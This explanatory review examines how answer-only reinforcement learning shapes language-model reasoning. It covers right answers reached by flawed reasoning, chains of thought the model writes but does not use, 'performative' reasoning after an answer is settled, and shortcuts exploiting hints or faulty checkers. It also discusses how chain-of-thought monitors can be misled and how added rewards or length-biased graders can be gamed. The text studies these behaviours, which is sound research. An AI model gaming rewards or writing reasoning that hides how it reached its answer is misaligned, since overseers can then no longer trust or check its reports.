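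The test shows that the model can often produce the answer without deriving it in writing, but it is weaker evidence that the model memorised the answer. A list of 64 candidates allows many guesses, and some of the published lists look like estimates. For a problem whose answer is 540, the candidates include 480, 600, 840, 900, 960, 1080, 1200 and 1440, all multiples of 60. A model that had picked up some features of the problem could write such a list without having seen the answer. The comparison is also small. If the 83% is based on the 21 Miracle Steps in the table, the 20-point gap is about four cases. Mang and colleagues call the link to memorisation correlational. Running the same probe on problems written after the model's training data ended would be a better test, because the model could not have memorised those answers.

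### Stronger models on hard-picked questions

Mang and colleagues tested whether larger models also reach right answers by unsound reasoning. They picked 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never by sound reasoning. Four leading models from 2025 each answered every question once, and people graded the solutions.

| Model | Flawed among right answers | Share |
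|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The questions were picked because they invite unsound solutions, so these rates don't measure how often the four models reason badly in general. The samples are also small, and 4 of 29 is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 31%. The annotators noted that o4-mini often wrote very short or truncated solutions, which were hard to assess and may have raised its rate.

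Most of the flaws are omissions. One question places the corners D, E, C and F of two rectangles on a single line, and all the models overlooked that the points could be in more than one order. On another question, GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering that a denominator might be zero. Claude 4 Sonnet found the solution to the same equation by trial and error, reported that some alternatives had failed, and declared it the only solution.

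### A reward for the route

As a remedy, Mang and colleagues propose a process reward tailored to each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for every training problem. A typical rubric gives points for checking the conditions a method needs and for linking each step to the last, and it must accept any valid method. Gemini then marks a large set of solutions against these rubrics, and a separate 4-billion-parameter model learns to predict the marks. This rubric reward model replaces the answer check in training.

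Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem ends in the right answer. Verified Pass@N also requires the successful attempt to pass a check of its reasoning. On AIME 2024, Verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% for the model trained on answers and 62.6% for the model trained on rubrics. The gap between the ordinary and verified scores narrowed from 31.2 to 21.3 points. If both gaps refer to 1,024 attempts, then 26 of the 35.9 points gained came from reaching more right answers, whether or not the reasoning was sound, and only 9.9 came from a closer match between right answers and sound reasoning.

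The verifier was again Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had also written the rubrics and marked the training data, so it could have favoured solutions in the style it had taught. Mang and colleagues checked its verdicts against human labels on about 860 right answers and found no such preference. Gemini accepted only 9 of the 304 solutions that people considered flawed. It also rejected 93 of the 555 that people considered sound, or 17%, which seems inconsistent with the paper's remark that it makes very few spurious accusations. But the rate was nearly the same for both models (16% and 17%), so these errors lower both verified scores without obviously favouring either model. The annotators could consult language models, which may have raised their agreement with Gemini somewhat.

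With 1,024 attempts, a verifier that rarely passes flawed reasoning can still affect the result. Suppose a model writes 35 solutions to a problem that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and none with sound reasoning. If the verifier passes each one with a probability of 3%, independently of the rest, there is a 66% chance that it passes at least one and the problem counts as solved by valid reasoning. Here, such errors probably helped the model trained on answers more, because 8 of Gemini's 9 misses were among that model's solutions.

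The human labels show a smaller improvement than the headline result. People found flaws in 152 of 403 right answers (38%) from the model trained on answers and in 153 of 457 (33%) from the model trained on rubrics, a difference that could be due to chance. The rubric model still produced more right answers with no flaws found, 304 compared with 251.

The reported 71% fall in Miracle Steps, from 175 to 50, may overstate the improvement. The count leaves out flawed solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have helped there. But training on rubrics pushes solutions towards full marks, so some solutions may still contain Miracle Steps and go uncounted because they now get full marks. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167, while errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118.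 Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer derivations, which leave more room for harmless slips.

The rubric reward model detected flawed-correct solutions better than the two alternatives tested. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.69, against 0.38 for an existing PRM and 0.55 for a language model prompted with the six kinds. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions it gave a perfect ten were flawed. The experiment also can't separate the value of rubrics from the value of Gemini, a much stronger model whose judgement influenced the policy through the rubrics and the marks. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that having Gemini score solutions without rubrics would have cost too much.

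Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, apply a similar idea to models that process both images and text. Their grader receives a full reference solution instead of just the final answer, so it can compare the steps and filter out responses that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They argue that an answer alone doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the reasoning is correct. In principle, the problem and the response are enough to determine this, but a reference solution helps because graders are too weak to work everything out without one.

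### The case that answer rewards favour valid reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend checking only the final answer. Their argument concerns GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

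Let $p$ be the share of responses with a valid chain of thought, $v$ the chance that a valid chain ends in the right answer, and $w$ the chance that an invalid one does. In a large group, the average reward is $\mu = pv + (1-p)w$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The average advantages are then

$$A_{\text{valid}} = \frac{(1-p)(v-w)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{invalid}} = -\frac{p\,(v-w)}{\sigma}.$$

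If valid chains reach the right answer more often than invalid ones ($v > w$), training favors valid chains on average, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. Suppose valid chains succeed 90% of the time, invalid ones succeed 40% of the time, and half of the responses are valid. The average reward is then 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.48, so the average advantage is +0.52 for valid chains and −0.52 for invalid ones.

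This is correct for the next update. Wen and colleagues also conclude that the share of valid chains keeps rising, because they expect $w$ to fall as training removes spurious shortcuts. On a single question, however, the reward raises $w$, because it reinforces invalid chains that end in the right answer and suppresses those that don't. In the example, 45% of all responses are valid and right, and 20% are invalid and right. Once training has removed the wrong answers, valid chains make up 45/65 of responses, or 69%, up from 50%. The share then stops rising because every response earns 1, so the standard deviation is zero and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

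### What other questions add

A model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so an update that favours a method on one question makes the method more likely on similar ones. Valid methods work on more questions than shortcuts do, so they have an advantage across many questions that they don't have on any single one.

At one extreme, the policy can't tell the questions apart and must use the valid method with the same probability on all of them. If the method gives the right answer on 90% of questions and a shortcut does so on 40%, using the method instead of the shortcut raises average reward by 0.5. With the drift penalty at $\beta = 0.02$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the valid method by $e^{25}$, so the policy almost never uses the shortcut, even on questions where it works. At the other extreme, the policy can recognise the 40% of questions on which the shortcut succeeds.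 It then loses no reward by using the shortcut on those questions, where valid and invalid reasoning are again tied.

Real models fall somewhere between, so much depends on the training questions. Striking out a shared digit works for only four two-digit fractions below 1 (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98), apart from those like 30/60, where the shared digit is a final zero and the step is valid. A model trained on many fractions will rarely be rewarded for the trick, while one trained only on those four always will be. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), a study of AI tutors, advises question writers to check whether known errors give the right answer, and to change the numbers if they do. The same check would help with training data. The 2022 ORM's behaviour also fits this account, since a grader trained on the answers to many problems can learn that valid steps predict a correct answer.

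The argument fails when the model has memorised answers. It can recall the answer and write plausible reasoning in front of it, which works on every question it remembers, whatever method the question calls for. This may even work better than deriving the answer, because the model can make mistakes while deriving it. Suppose that on such questions valid chains succeed 90% of the time and chains built around a recalled answer succeed 95% of the time.

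| Question | Valid chains succeed | Invalid chains succeed | Advantage of valid | Advantage of invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the model | 90% | 40% | +0.52 | −0.52 |
| Both routes equally reliable | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Answer memorised | 90% | 95% | −0.09 | +0.09 |

(Half of the responses are valid in each row.) On memorised questions, training now works against valid reasoning. If the policy cannot tell memorised questions from new ones, training still favours valid reasoning overall until memorised questions make up 91% of the training set, measured in plain reward. GRPO lowers that threshold to 85%, because dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly every response succeeds. However, a model that has memorised an answer presumably has some internal sign of it. If the policy can act on that sign, it can derive answers to new questions and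 recall the rest, which earns more training reward than deriving them all.

Wen and colleagues concede that invalid chains can succeed more often when a model's existing biases happen to give the right answer, and that training may then reinforce them. Their theorem covers only training questions, so they rely on experiments to support their claim that valid reasoning carries over to new questions.

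### The evidence from training runs

In those experiments, Wen and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on answers. Earlier work had found that the base model catches up in Pass@K if both models get enough attempts, which suggested that the training adds no new ability. Wen and colleagues replied that the base model often reaches correct answers through unsound reasoning. Their metric, CoT-Pass@K, counts a correct answer only if a judge also approves the chain of thought. By this metric, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result matters more because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and there was no improvement on a fifth benchmark with many physics problems.

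They also repeated the training run and had the judge grade solutions throughout. Among right answers to training questions, the share with approved reasoning rose from the first steps. But after 180 steps, nearly all answers to the easier questions were right, while a substantial fraction of the chains were still flawed. This pattern is expected from the single-question arithmetic. Right answers also increased faster than valid reasoning on harder questions.

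These results all depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which graded each chain several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand on difficult problems. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested it more systematically in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They damaged 720 solutions with right answers in controlled ways, for example by changing one number midway through the reasoning. The judge accepted 90% of the intact solutions and 92% of those with a changed number. When they replaced only the final answer with a wrong one, it still accepted 71%.

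A single altered number is a mild fault that a lenient grader might treat as a typo, so the test doesn't show that the judge would approve the struck-out sixes. But it removes most of the reason to trust the judge's approval as proof of valid reasoning. The judge rejected many solutions from the untrained Qwen2.5 model, and Wen and colleagues found real flaws in some of these when they read them. It remains uncertain how much of the measured improvement came from better logic and how much from tidier or more complete solutions.

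Such graders are particularly weak at detecting missing derivations. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), language-model judges passed between 78% and 99% of solutions with a required computation deleted. The paper notes that passing them can be defensible when the rest of the solution implies the missing step. But a judge that does this is poorly suited to catching Miracle Steps, where the derivation is missing because the model never had one.

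### Newer models

Taşaltı and colleagues also applied CoT-Pass@K to models from 2026. With 64 attempts per question, requiring the judge's approval lowered the score by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, but by only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Their main judge, a larger model than the one Wen and colleagues used, approved 62% of right answers from the older models and 95% from the newer ones. Flawed-correct solutions may have become rarer, but this judge also missed the altered numbers, so the newer models could equally be writing flawed solutions that a weak grader approves.

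Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) studied stronger systems in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They collected one solution from each of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to each of 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, two language models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a reasoning error.

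Only 2 of the 24 errors were in the argument that supported the answer. Eight were in a line of thought that the model had dropped or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips too small to matter. In one of the two serious cases, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. It answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. Amplitude is a different quantity, but the frequency happens to go down too. In the other case, the model had to count how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. It claimed that two values coincide exactly, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right.

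Two in 154 is far lower than the 38% that Mang and colleagues found, but the standards differ too much for a direct comparison. Yeadon and colleagues counted a step as an error only if it made a false claim. They did not count unsupported but plausible claims or omitted proofs, so many overgeneralisations, unchecked assumptions and Miracle Steps would have passed. They could also see the right answer when they set the labels, and warn that this may have hidden subtle errors. The models also differ widely in size, and neither study graded the same model before and after training on answers, as would be needed to show whether the reward itself makes unsound right answers more or less common.

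## Do models trained on answers use the reasoning they write?

A model can write a valid chain of thought without using it to produce the answer. For example, it may recall that 16/64 equals 1/4 and write out the division anyway. An outcome reward trains the model to rely on its written steps only when doing so makes a correct answer more likely, and a model can learn many tasks without those steps.

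Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how often this happens. They trained small models on puzzles, using a plain answer check as the reward, and tracked two properties of the reasoning chains. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the chain. Sufficiency is whether another reader could get the answer from the chain alone.

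### Cut the chain short, or hide the question

To measure causal importance, Yu and colleagues cut a chain of $T$ tokens after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives to the answer it reached with the full chain, and $p_T$ the probability it gives to that answer after the full chain. Causal importance averages the gap between the two over all cuts:

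$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}.$$

Here $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose two models write the sound marble response word for word, but one has to work out the answer and the other recalls it. With four cuts instead of one at every token, the probabilities of 1/4 might look like this:

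| Model | After a quarter of the chain | Half | Three quarters | All | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| Recalls it | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.004 |

To measure sufficiency, Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the chain and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o mini. This verifier uses the chain to reach an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The sound marble response scores 1 because it still contains 16/64 and the instruction to divide by 16. A chain that reads "Compare the red marbles with the total and simplify" scores 0 because the verifier can work out 1/4 with the question but has no numbers to use without it.

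Neither measure detects invalid reasoning. Anyone who follows the struck-out sixes gets 1/4, so that chain is sufficient. It is also causally important if the model has no other way to reach 1/4. The chain that ends in 1/3 can also score high on both measures.

### Forty puzzles

The puzzles came from ReasoningGym, a collection of tasks that a program can generate and grade, such as rotating a matrix, solving a small sudoku or finding the shortest path through a grid. Yu and colleagues picked 40 tasks, mostly ones that Qwen2.5-3B sometimes solved before training. They trained a separate copy of the model on each task with GRPO, using 20,000 examples and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. They repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. All four models could already follow instructions, but none had been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning.

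For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Tasks whose chains scored low before training tended to score low afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency. On a task that asks for a series of changes to a matrix, the model became more accurate while its chains shrank to a list of the operations, with no intermediate matrices. By the end of training on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, Llama 3.2-3B's whole chain was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

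A chain can have a low causal importance score even when the model uses it. If the probability of the answer jumps from 0.05 to 0.98 after the first tenth of a chain and then stays there, the score is only about 0.08, even though that first tenth was essential. Yu and colleagues got better evidence from a control experiment, in which they trained the models again with a prompt that required an immediate answer. On tasks where the chains had looked unused, with both measures ending below 0.15, the models trained to reason finished about 5 points less accurate than the models trained to answer directly. The models therefore hadn't needed the chains to learn those tasks. On the remaining tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate.

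Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Below that, sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks. A plausible explanation is that such a large gain usually requires a method the model can't carry out without writing out the steps, but the threshold is only a pattern in these 40 tasks. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, both measures improved even though accuracy rose by only 45 points, from 11% to 56%. Causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. The 7-billion-parameter model's chains also generally became more sufficient on the puzzles, although some tasks still ended with causal importance near zero.

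An example from MATH in the paper shows that these gains are weak evidence of valid reasoning. The problem is to find the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$. That region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). This is the wrong region, but its area also happens to be 4.5. The solution is therefore flawed-correct, even though its chain is longer and more explicit than the one before training and a verifier could follow it to the answer.

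### Two remedies, and whether the added reward can be gamed

Yu and colleagues first tried a little supervised training before reinforcement learning. They took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, used OpenAI's o3-mini to write worked solutions, and trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers. They then ran reinforcement learning on answers as before.

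| Worked solutions imitated | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached 50% to 63% with the larger sets of them. The solutions evidently taught the model methods it had not found by itself, and once it had a written method that worked, the answer reward favoured using it. This remedy therefore needs a stronger model or a person who can already do the task.

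The other remedy needs no worked solutions. It adds the sufficiency score, or a cheaper version of the causal importance score with ten cuts, to the answer reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}.$$

With a weight of 1, either addition raised its own measure and generally the other one too, while accuracy stayed about the same.

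An obvious way to game the sufficiency reward is to copy the question into the chain, so that the verifier has the question in both conditions. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter score, computed after also deleting any paraphrase of the question, and the gains remained. Rewarding one measure also raised the other, which is further evidence against simple gaming, since a trick aimed at one would often leave the other unchanged.

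The model can still earn the bonus with a wrong answer, because the bonus doesn't depend on correctness. At a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient chain earns as much as a right answer with an insufficient one. Where the model rarely finds the right answer, writing clear but wrong chains is the easier way to earn reward. Some of the published chains are like this. In one task, the model must find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the sufficiency reward, it counted ten swaps for each of two patterns, though three swaps are enough for the string it quotes, and concluded that the answer was −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". After training with the causal importance reward, it listed about forty unexplained numbers and gave 557 as its answer. The causal importance score rewards answers that are hard to predict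 before the chain states them, and an invented number is hard to predict.

That score could also be gamed, because its probabilities come from the model being trained. The model could raise its score by getting worse at answering from a shortened chain, rather than by making better use of the full one, or by leaving the decisive number until the last line. The experiments don't show either behaviour, but they covered small models and short runs, and a longer run would give the model more opportunity to learn one.

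### When the answer comes before the argument

Much larger models also settle on answers early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion). At successive points in a chain of reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations. They prompted the model to answer immediately. They also gave another language model, the monitor, only the text written so far. If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer but is still writing as though undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning.

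On MMLU-Redux, a broad multiple-choice exam that mostly tests recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor became accurate only later. To compare datasets, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy changed over the chain. For R1 this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where all three predictions improved together. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the difference was smaller on the harder questions but did not disappear. On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", R1's probe was over 90% confident in an answer before the chain began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

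Even on GPQA-Diamond, R1 wrote much of its text after its answer was mostly settled. Stopping once the probe was 80% confident kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report a similar pattern across several families of reasoning models. The answer often stabilized in a single step, well before the end of the chain, and later steps did not change its probability. Stopping at that step shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

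These results concern whole chains, but *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores single steps. It slightly changes the numbers in a step and measures how much the probability of the final answer changes, once with the earlier steps intact and once with their numbers changed too. The score is the average of the two changes, ignoring their direction. If the probability moves from 0.98 to 0.974 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.300 to 0.298 with them altered, the score is (0.006 + 0.002)/2 = 0.004. The paper calls steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On MATH, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B.

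These percentages may be too high, because a model that treats an altered number as a mistake and corrects it without saying so will seem to ignore a step that it did read. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as approximate. But deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, which is hard to explain if most of those steps were necessary.

The two studies' findings about moments when a model stops to reconsider or check itself seem to conflict but are compatible, since a model may write more checks when it is uncertain and still make no use of a particular one. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such moments reflect real uncertainty, and their abstract says that the moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's prediction shifts a lot. Their figures are less clear-cut. Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking made up 2.0% of steps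 in responses where R1's probe stayed above 90% confidence throughout, against 4.5% in the rest. They also found no consistent link between the timing of these moments and shifts in the probe's confidence. Zhao and colleagues found that some self-checks are decorative. When they corrupted the earlier steps, the model could write a correct check and still give the wrong answer.

### Early certainty as a sign of a shortcut

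An early answer is more worrying when it comes from something other than the problem. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models with 3 and 4 billion parameters three kinds of shortcut. In the maths version, some prompts said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Other models trained on questions whose index number was secretly the answer, or with a checker that wrongly accepted any multiple of 5. The models still wrote plausible derivations.

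To detect these cases, Zhang and colleagues forced the model to begin an answer after each step and measured how concentrated its probabilities were on a few possible next tokens. The probabilities were highly concentrated early in chains that relied on a shortcut, and became so gradually in the others. On maths, the resulting score was higher for a random shortcut chain than for a random chain without one 78% to 95% of the time, depending on the model and the shortcut, and on code 64% to 77% of the time. GPT-4o, given only the text, did worse on maths, with F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.66, compared with 0.73 to 0.95 for Zhang and colleagues' method.

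This test would be misleading on easy questions, because it could flag an honest model that already knows the answer. R1's early certainty on MMLU-Redux, for example, presumably came from knowledge. Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging maths problems, and in the hint settings they defined a shortcut as an answer that is right with the hint and wrong without it. Distinguishing a shortcut from knowledge requires removing the suspected hint and checking whether the answer changes.

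Reward models that read only the text also miss some shortcut reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested two leading ones on a mix of honest and shortcut responses. Among the maths responses the models accepted, the share with honest reasoning was 9.4 percentage points lower than the share with correct answers. The gap narrowed when the researchers added a warning to the responses that the certainty score had flagged.

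### Can training on answers make reasoning more revealing?

Some researchers have reported that chains become easier to monitor early in RLVR, although the training doesn't reward this. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined this in two models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, that had already learned to write long chains. In their main test, they insert a hint into the question, and a monitor judges from the chain whether the hint influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases that the monitor catches times the share of uninfluenced cases that it clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.6.

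The score improved, but how much depended on the training questions. Its largest gain in the first 300 steps was 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, 0.11 with maths and 0.06 with science. Between steps 300 and 800 it gained at most another 0.09, and with maths it fell by 0.04. Better accuracy did not reliably go with a better score. The smaller model's score averaged 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones.

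The improvement is also weaker evidence that models use the reasoning they write than the title suggests. Xiong and colleagues attribute it mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. Models with higher scores tended to attend less to the chain of thought when producing the answer. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which a model attends closely to the question, including the hint, and mentions the hint in its chain of thought without using that chain to reach its answer.

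A second test therefore changed the conclusion of a chain and checked whether the final answer changed to match. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two scores rose and fell together on most tasks, which suggests that reliance on the chain improved as well. The link was less consistent in the smaller model. These results are compatible with the puzzle experiments, in which the models started with no such training and the initial quality of their chains predicted the final quality. Answer rewards seem able to strengthen a model's existing habit of using its chain, but they don't reliably create that habit.

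### From small puzzle solvers to large systems

One small model whose answers don't depend on its written reasoning is enough to refute the claim that rewarding correct answers guarantees such dependence. But the rate of 19 tasks in 40 shouldn't carry over to larger systems. Yu and colleagues chose tasks to suit a 3-billion-parameter model and trained on one task at a time, and some of the puzzles, such as rotating a 2-by-2 matrix, need hardly any working. A large developer trains on a broad mixture that includes problems no model can answer without extensive working.

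The effect of model size also varies. Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in larger models on MATH, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that the largest model in the R1 family settled on its MMLU answers earliest. Both results fit the finding from the control experiment on puzzles that a model uses its chain of thought when it can't answer without one. A larger model knows more facts, so it needs less reasoning on a recall test, but competition maths still requires calculation. If this explanation is right, large models should produce reasoning they don't use most often on questions that are easy for them, and the number of such questions grows as models improve.

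The large-model studies examined finished models, so they can't show whether the answer reward caused the idle text. Boppana and colleagues suggest that it contributed, since an answer reward encourages relevant text but doesn't penalise a model for writing too much or hiding an early decision. They also note that R1's reward was more complicated than a plain answer check. Training one large model twice on the same questions, with and without a chain of thought, would show which questions need the chain and whether the reward trains the model to use it there.

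## Why do rewards favour longer reasoning, and when is the extra length padding?

An answer checker gives a padded response the same reward as a short one, so it doesn't directly reward length. Yet responses often grow longer during training, as they did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that many researchers took this growth as a sign of better reasoning. The growth can also come from a grader that gives long text higher scores, or from an update formula that penalises long wrong answers less than short ones. Either can add length that doesn't improve the answer.

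### Graders that prefer long text

Length bias first attracted attention in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the policy trains against the reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the resulting improvement came from length alone. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and three sets of preferences: human judgements of long answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack) and synthetic preferences about dialogue (RLCD). They sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each band, so length could explain almost none of the gain.

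| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is a rough estimate, because few of the trained model's responses were as short as the original model's. A stronger drift penalty kept the lengths closer together in another run, where the estimated share was 15%.

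The last column comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with the formula $1 - |\text{length}/L - 1|$, which is highest for a response of exactly $L$ tokens and ignores content. Simulated judges built on OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the original model about as often as they preferred a policy trained on a real reward model. The judges may favour long text, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the longest of eight responses from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while responses from the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discourages easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and leaves more descriptive writing.

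They traced most of the bias to the reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length within a batch was 0.72. Balancing the training pairs by length lowered it to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The model had evidently learned little from these preferences besides length. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues call such traits "survivor features" because they survive the compression into a single score.

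### Has the bias reversed?

Some newer reward models have the opposite fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on GSM8K questions. For each question, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model supplied a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477 words). The first two numeric columns show how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

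| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution verbose | Verbose, after debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa has the classic bias toward longer solutions. It does no better than guessing when the lengths are similar, and it looks accurate only when the correct solution is the longer one. The four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution is verbose. Their developers trained them on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Faults in the rewrites could also explain some of the loss, since a small model wrote them.

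This reversal applies to deliberately padded maths solutions, not to length in general. On RewardBench2, a broad benchmark for reward models, the same four models still tend to score longer responses higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. These correlations pool responses to different prompts, so they may partly reflect prompts that call for longer answers. Among 64 ordinary responses to the same GSM8K question, each model's average correlation between length and score is between −0.02 and 0.03, so length hardly matters.

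GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the within-question figure is the most relevant one for training. By that measure, the newer reward models would initially give a policy little incentive to lengthen or shorten its maths solutions. The test with verbose rewrites suggests that a policy would lose reward if it began to pad heavily. It would also lose reward for some solutions that need to be long, because these models sometimes score a short wrong solution higher than a long right one.

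### Long steps and process reward models

All of these models score whole responses. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *CoLD* that PRMs are biased towards long steps. They lengthened correct and incorrect steps by duplicating text or by asking a language model to rewrite them more verbosely while preserving the meaning. The same PRM then gave the longer versions higher scores. The plotted results are for the rewrites, which, unlike duplicated text, can make a step clearer or add a missing justification. In those cases, a higher score could be fair.

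The bias varies between PRMs, so Zheng and colleagues seem to overstate it when they call it pervasive. Two PRMs barely reacted to added verbosity in PRM-BiasBench, a separate set of tests. In Zheng and colleagues' own results, when choosing among 16 solutions to each MATH problem, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels picked solutions averaging 459 tokens, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM picked solutions averaging 595 tokens from the same policy. A developer therefore has to test the particular PRM for it.

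The bias's effect on training depends on how the PRM's step scores are combined. Zheng and colleagues rank a solution by its lowest step score, so a policy trained on that score would gain from longer steps but not from more of them. Summing the scores also rewards extra steps, as in the padded marble response, even when the PRM has no length bias.

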